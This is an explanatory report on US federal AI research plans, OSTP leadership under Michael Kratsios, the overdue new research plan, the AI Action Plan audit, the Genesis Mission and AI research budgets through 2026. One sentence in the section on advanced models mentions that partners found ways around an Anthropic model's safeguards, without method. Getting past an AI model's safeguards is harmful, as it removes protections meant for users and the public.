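The 2016 plan set no budgets or deadlines, and the task force said the order of its strategies was not a ranking. The officials who signed its covering letter wrote that it did not define research agendas for individual agencies, and Kratsios wrote the same in 2019. He added that the plan provided "an expectation for the overall portfolio" of federal AI research, but gave no figures. The list of strategies has only grown, and almost any AI research an agency might want to fund would fit at least one of the nine, so the plans are a weak guide for choosing between projects.

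Without targets, it is also hard to tell when a strategy has succeeded. In 2016 the task force found that there were no official data on the AI research workforce, and recommended that NITRD study that workforce. In 2023 the title of the seventh strategy still began "Better understand", and the first item the National Science and Technology Council listed under it was to describe and evaluate the workforce.

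The reply to this criticism is that the plans were meant as a shared framework. The 2016 task force wanted agencies to use its plan to find gaps in research and track the spending meant to fill them, while keeping to their own missions and budgets. The task force could not have done much more, since OMB and Congress decide what agencies spend. It recommended that agencies later work out together how to carry out the plan, and that NITRD consider setting up a working group on AI.

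In the 2019 plan, the National Science and Technology Council presented the three layers of committees, including the new NITRD working group, as the way to carry out the 2016 recommendation on coordination. The committees gave agencies a place to coordinate, but that was not the same as the "detailed roadmaps" the 2016 task force had also requested. The 2019 plan repeated that request.

NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* describes federal AI research by strategy, sector and agency. It shows that agencies were active across the plan's subjects, but it is weaker evidence that the plan made a difference. NITRD organised the report around the eight strategies of the 2019 edition, although it covers work going back to 2016, when the eighth did not yet exist. Agencies might also have funded many of the same projects without a plan. NSF, for example, had supported AI research long before there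 was one. NITRD drew three main messages from the record, all favourable: federal research was broad and deep, the country benefited from having many agencies fund it, and it had produced important breakthroughs.

The 2023 edition was the first published after Congress required the plan to include goals and metrics. It ends with a one-page section, absent from both earlier editions, on evaluating how agencies carry out the plan and the National AI Initiative Act. As evidence of financial support, the National Science and Technology Council cited the President's budget request for 2023, that year's appropriations law, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which backed an expansion of federal research.

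## Who has led this work since January 2025, and what became of the new plan?

Michael Kratsios has led the White House's work on AI research since the Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025. That spring his office began replacing the 2023 research plan, but there is no sign that a new plan had come out by early December 2026. Agencies have instead worked from the AI Action Plan, yearly memos on research budgets, and the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science.

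### Kratsios's second term

Kratsios has more authority than he had in Trump's first term, when Droegemeier ran OSTP. Besides directing the office, he is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a title Droegemeier never held. That post needs no Senate confirmation and lets him advise the President in confidence, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a staff paper for a budget hearing. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists him as the council's chair and Lisa Friedersdorf of OSTP as its executive director. He also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, most of whose members come from outside government.

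The law also gives Kratsios the Select Committee seat he first took in 2018, as long as the committee serves as the statutory interagency committee.

His office is still small. Congress gave OSTP about $8 million for each of the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and the administration asked for the same amount for 2027. OSTP's own budget paid for the equivalent of 24 full-time employees in 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026, according to the House Science Committee.

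### The committees since 2025

It is hard to tell how active the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee are. GAO was still describing the Select Committee in September 2025, but three later documents on federal AI work mention neither body: the May 2026 supplement; the July 2026 budget memo *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, by Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought (2026); and the Wilson Center's outside audit from August, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The memo mentions the NSTC once, as one of several ways for agencies to coordinate regional spending.

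The supplement also serves as the annual report to Congress that the Act requires from the interagency committee, but a different NSTC body, the subcommittee in charge of NITRD, produced it. The front matter lists the council's two leaders and many agencies, but no chairs for either AI committee. The supplement doesn't mention the National AI Initiative Office either. It was also late. The Act requires the report within 90 days of the President's budget request. Trump sent Congress the 2026 request on 2 May 2025, and the report is dated a year later.

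None of these documents is a committee roster, so what they leave out does not prove that the committees have stopped meeting. They also don't show who holds the rotating seat beside Kratsios. If Commerce still fills its turn with the under secretary for standards and technology, as it did in 2023, its choice would be Arvind Raman, an engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed on 18 May 2026.

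### The plan that has not appeared

On 29 April 2025, NITRD's coordination office published a request for information on OSTP's behalf. The office gave the public a month to suggest how the government could rewrite the Biden administration's plan so that the United States would become "the unrivaled world leader in AI". The new plan would map out federal research for the next three to five years. Its aims were faster innovation, greater economic and national security, "human flourishing" and continued American dominance in AI.

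The office posted 333 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. That is more than the 2016, 2018 and 2022 requests drew combined. OSTP also planned to use the comments already submitted for the AI Action Plan, which the House Science Committee put at more than 10,000.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, recommended that OSTP lead the publication of a new national AI research plan. Kratsios wrote the Action Plan with two others, so he was in effect assigning this work to his own office. The new plan was to favour theoretical, computational and experimental research that advances what AI can do. It was also to seek fundamental advances in interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

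The May 2026 supplement gives some further idea of what the new plan might contain. In it the National Science and Technology Council sorted federal AI research under six headings:

- next-generation AI research;
- collaboration between people and AI;
- the security and resilience of AI systems;
- datasets, testing environments and training resources;
- standards, benchmarks and evaluation;
- partnerships, both with companies and abroad.

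These match seven of the 2023 plan's nine strategies, and the supplement covers an eighth, on the workforce, in a separate chapter. Only the strategy on AI's ethical, legal and social effects has no counterpart. Safety appears mainly as security, though the security heading includes research on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer.

The evidence that OSTP has not finished the plan is indirect but fairly strong. On 4 December 2026 the White House page for OSTP listed ten recent items, dating back to 22 May, and none was a research plan. But the list is incomplete, since it omits a national security strategy that OSTP prepared in August. The supplement and the July memo are better evidence. In the supplement, the National Science and Technology Council justified its AI spending by citing the Action Plan, and in the memo, Kratsios and Vought justified theirs by citing the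 Genesis Mission. Both documents would have been obvious places to cite a new research plan.

Congress requires the White House to produce a *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* after each national security strategy. In the 2026 edition, OSTP updated the official list of critical technologies and promised to work with the National Security Council on more detailed plans for those technologies, including AI. In an article about the strategy, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, published on the news site The Next Web on 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote that OSTP still owed an AI plan. Stan probably meant the AI plan promised in the strategy, not the new plan this section covers. Stan expected it to settle whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count as a priority.

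OSTP therefore seems to owe two plans. The security plan is supposed to explain how the United States can stay ahead in AI and to allow for "competitor moves and countermoves". It could hardly replace the research plan, because Congress wants that plan to deal with bias and other social questions too.

Only the research plan has a deadline in law. Counting from the 2023 edition, it was about seven months late by December 2026.

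### The AI Action Plan and its audit

The Action Plan covers far more than research. Kratsios wrote it with David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also serving as national security adviser, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. They took the 180 days Trump had allowed in a January 2025 order. Their 103 recommendations fall under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the results. When Kratsios described the plan's priorities to Congress in January 2026, he named removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology, but did not list research separately.

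The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, checked the public record on all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The Wilson Center called this significant progress because most of the recommendations had moved forward, but its standard was modest. It counted a recommendation as "completed" if an agency had produced a public administrative output, and most of the evidence was guidance, task forces, calls for proposals, requests for comment and similar outputs. There was much less evidence of trained workers, finished buildings or better government purchasing. By the Wilson Center's standard, the research plan might count as partly implemented, because OSTP has held the consultation.

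Some of the clearest results were in research. The National AI Research Resource, the shared facility that Parker and Gianchandani's task force designed, had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors. NSF had announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program and run remotely. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI, had published evaluations of several Chinese models. The Wilson Center found no evidence that other agencies used these evaluations to make decisions.

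### Budget memos and the Genesis Mission

For research agencies, the joint memos from OSTP and OMB probably matter more than the Action Plan. In the first of the new term, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (23 September 2025), Vought and Kratsios set out what agencies should favour in their 2027 budgets. Axios reported that AI and quantum computing came first (*AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, 2025).

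The second memo, dated 21 July 2026, was more demanding. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as a central research priority and to note their proposals for it in their 2028 budget submissions. They also gave every agency with at least $3 billion for research 90 days to send them an action plan on reforms to grants, hiring and evaluation, with timelines and the offices responsible. The national AI research plans never included such instructions.

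Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to the White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The July memo asks agencies to pay for four kinds of work:

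- research that uses AI as a scientific instrument in its own right, and not only to speed up existing methods;
- models trained for particular sciences, such as materials or fusion;
- datasets for training them, including the failed experiments that researchers usually discard;
- automated laboratories in which AI proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results.

This differs from the 2016, 2019 and 2023 plans, which were mostly about research on AI itself. Kratsios and Vought explained the change by saying they did not want to crowd areas of AI research where private money was already plentiful. The 2016 task force had used the same principle to argue for long-term research on AI itself. Kratsios and Vought still want foundational research in computer science, but the largest new effort applies AI to other sciences. That work may not produce the advances in interpretability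 and control that the Action Plan called for.

According to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission, which he called "the crown jewel of American AI for science". The agencies include Energy, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, NASA and NIST. Agencies can make such commitments from funds they already have, so the $5 billion may not all be new money.

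### How much the government spends on AI research

The supplement divides federal spending on AI research into two parts, one for work whose main subject is AI and one for the AI share of work in fields such as robotics, data analysis and cybersecurity.

| Fiscal year | Mainly AI | AI share of other fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2025 (estimated) | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
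| 2026 (requested) | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

The 2026 request for AI research funding was about a third lower than the estimate for 2025. The administration asked to cut funding for all the computing research that NITRD coordinates by the same proportion, from $11.6 billion to $7.8 billion, so AI was cut as much as the rest despite being listed as the top priority. The National Institutes of Health and NSF account for about two-thirds of the drop in AI funding.

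The National Science and Technology Council gave two explanations. It said that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests because agencies fund more proposals than they planned, and that agencies were also looking for savings. The first explanation has some merit, since Congress sets the final amounts. Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion for 2026, more than twice what the administration then requested for 2027. Actual AI spending in 2026 was probably well above $2.8 billion.

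It would still be far below what some advisers have wanted. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by fiscal 2026. The administration requested less than a tenth of that amount for fiscal 2026, even with defence research included.

Lawmakers questioned Kratsios about the proposed budget cuts at a House hearing on 22 July 2026, a day after he and Vought signed their memo, and the committee split along party lines. The administration wanted to cut NSF's 2027 budget by $4.8 billion, to $4.0 billion, and NIST's by more than half. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios acknowledged overall federal research funding would fall.

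He answered that American science needed reform and a new focus. According to the memo, the government already spends more on research than ever, yet major breakthroughs have become less frequent, and industry now pays for a growing share of even basic research. The memo therefore recommends that public money go to foundational work that companies will not fund, and that agencies try faster grants, longer grants and new kinds of institution.

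NSF already funds much of the work that the memo favours. In 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, mathematics and the physical sciences, according to the House Science Committee. Better ways of awarding grants might make up for a small cut, but probably not for the loss of more than half of NSF's budget. Genesis money could replace some of the lost funding, mainly for scientists whose work uses AI.

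The case against the NIST cut is weaker than it looks from the total alone. About two-thirds of the reduction comes from ending one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026, and most of the rest from closing a programme that helps small manufacturers. The administration wanted to raise NIST's spending on AI from $56 million to $73 million, with nearly all of the increase going to expand CAISI.

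### Renewing the National AI Initiative Act

The Act's programme runs until 2031, so renewal is not urgent, but both chambers took up the subject in early 2026. The House Science Committee put it on the agenda for its January hearing. In the U.S. Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill on 26 February 2026 that covers some of the same subjects, including AI standards, evaluation tools and support for research. His co-sponsors were Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

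### Decisions on the most capable models

Research coordination has become a smaller part of AI policy as the government has begun to intervene in the release of advanced models. Other officials have made many of the decisions to intervene. In June 2026, for example, the administration used export controls to temporarily limit foreign access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Trump has also directed national security agencies to speed up their access to advanced models.

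On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change as the start of a new era. Within a week he created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

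The force's job is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). That could give Clayton a say in much of what OSTP has coordinated since 2025. But under the Act, the committee that Kratsios co-chairs is still responsible for the overdue research plan.
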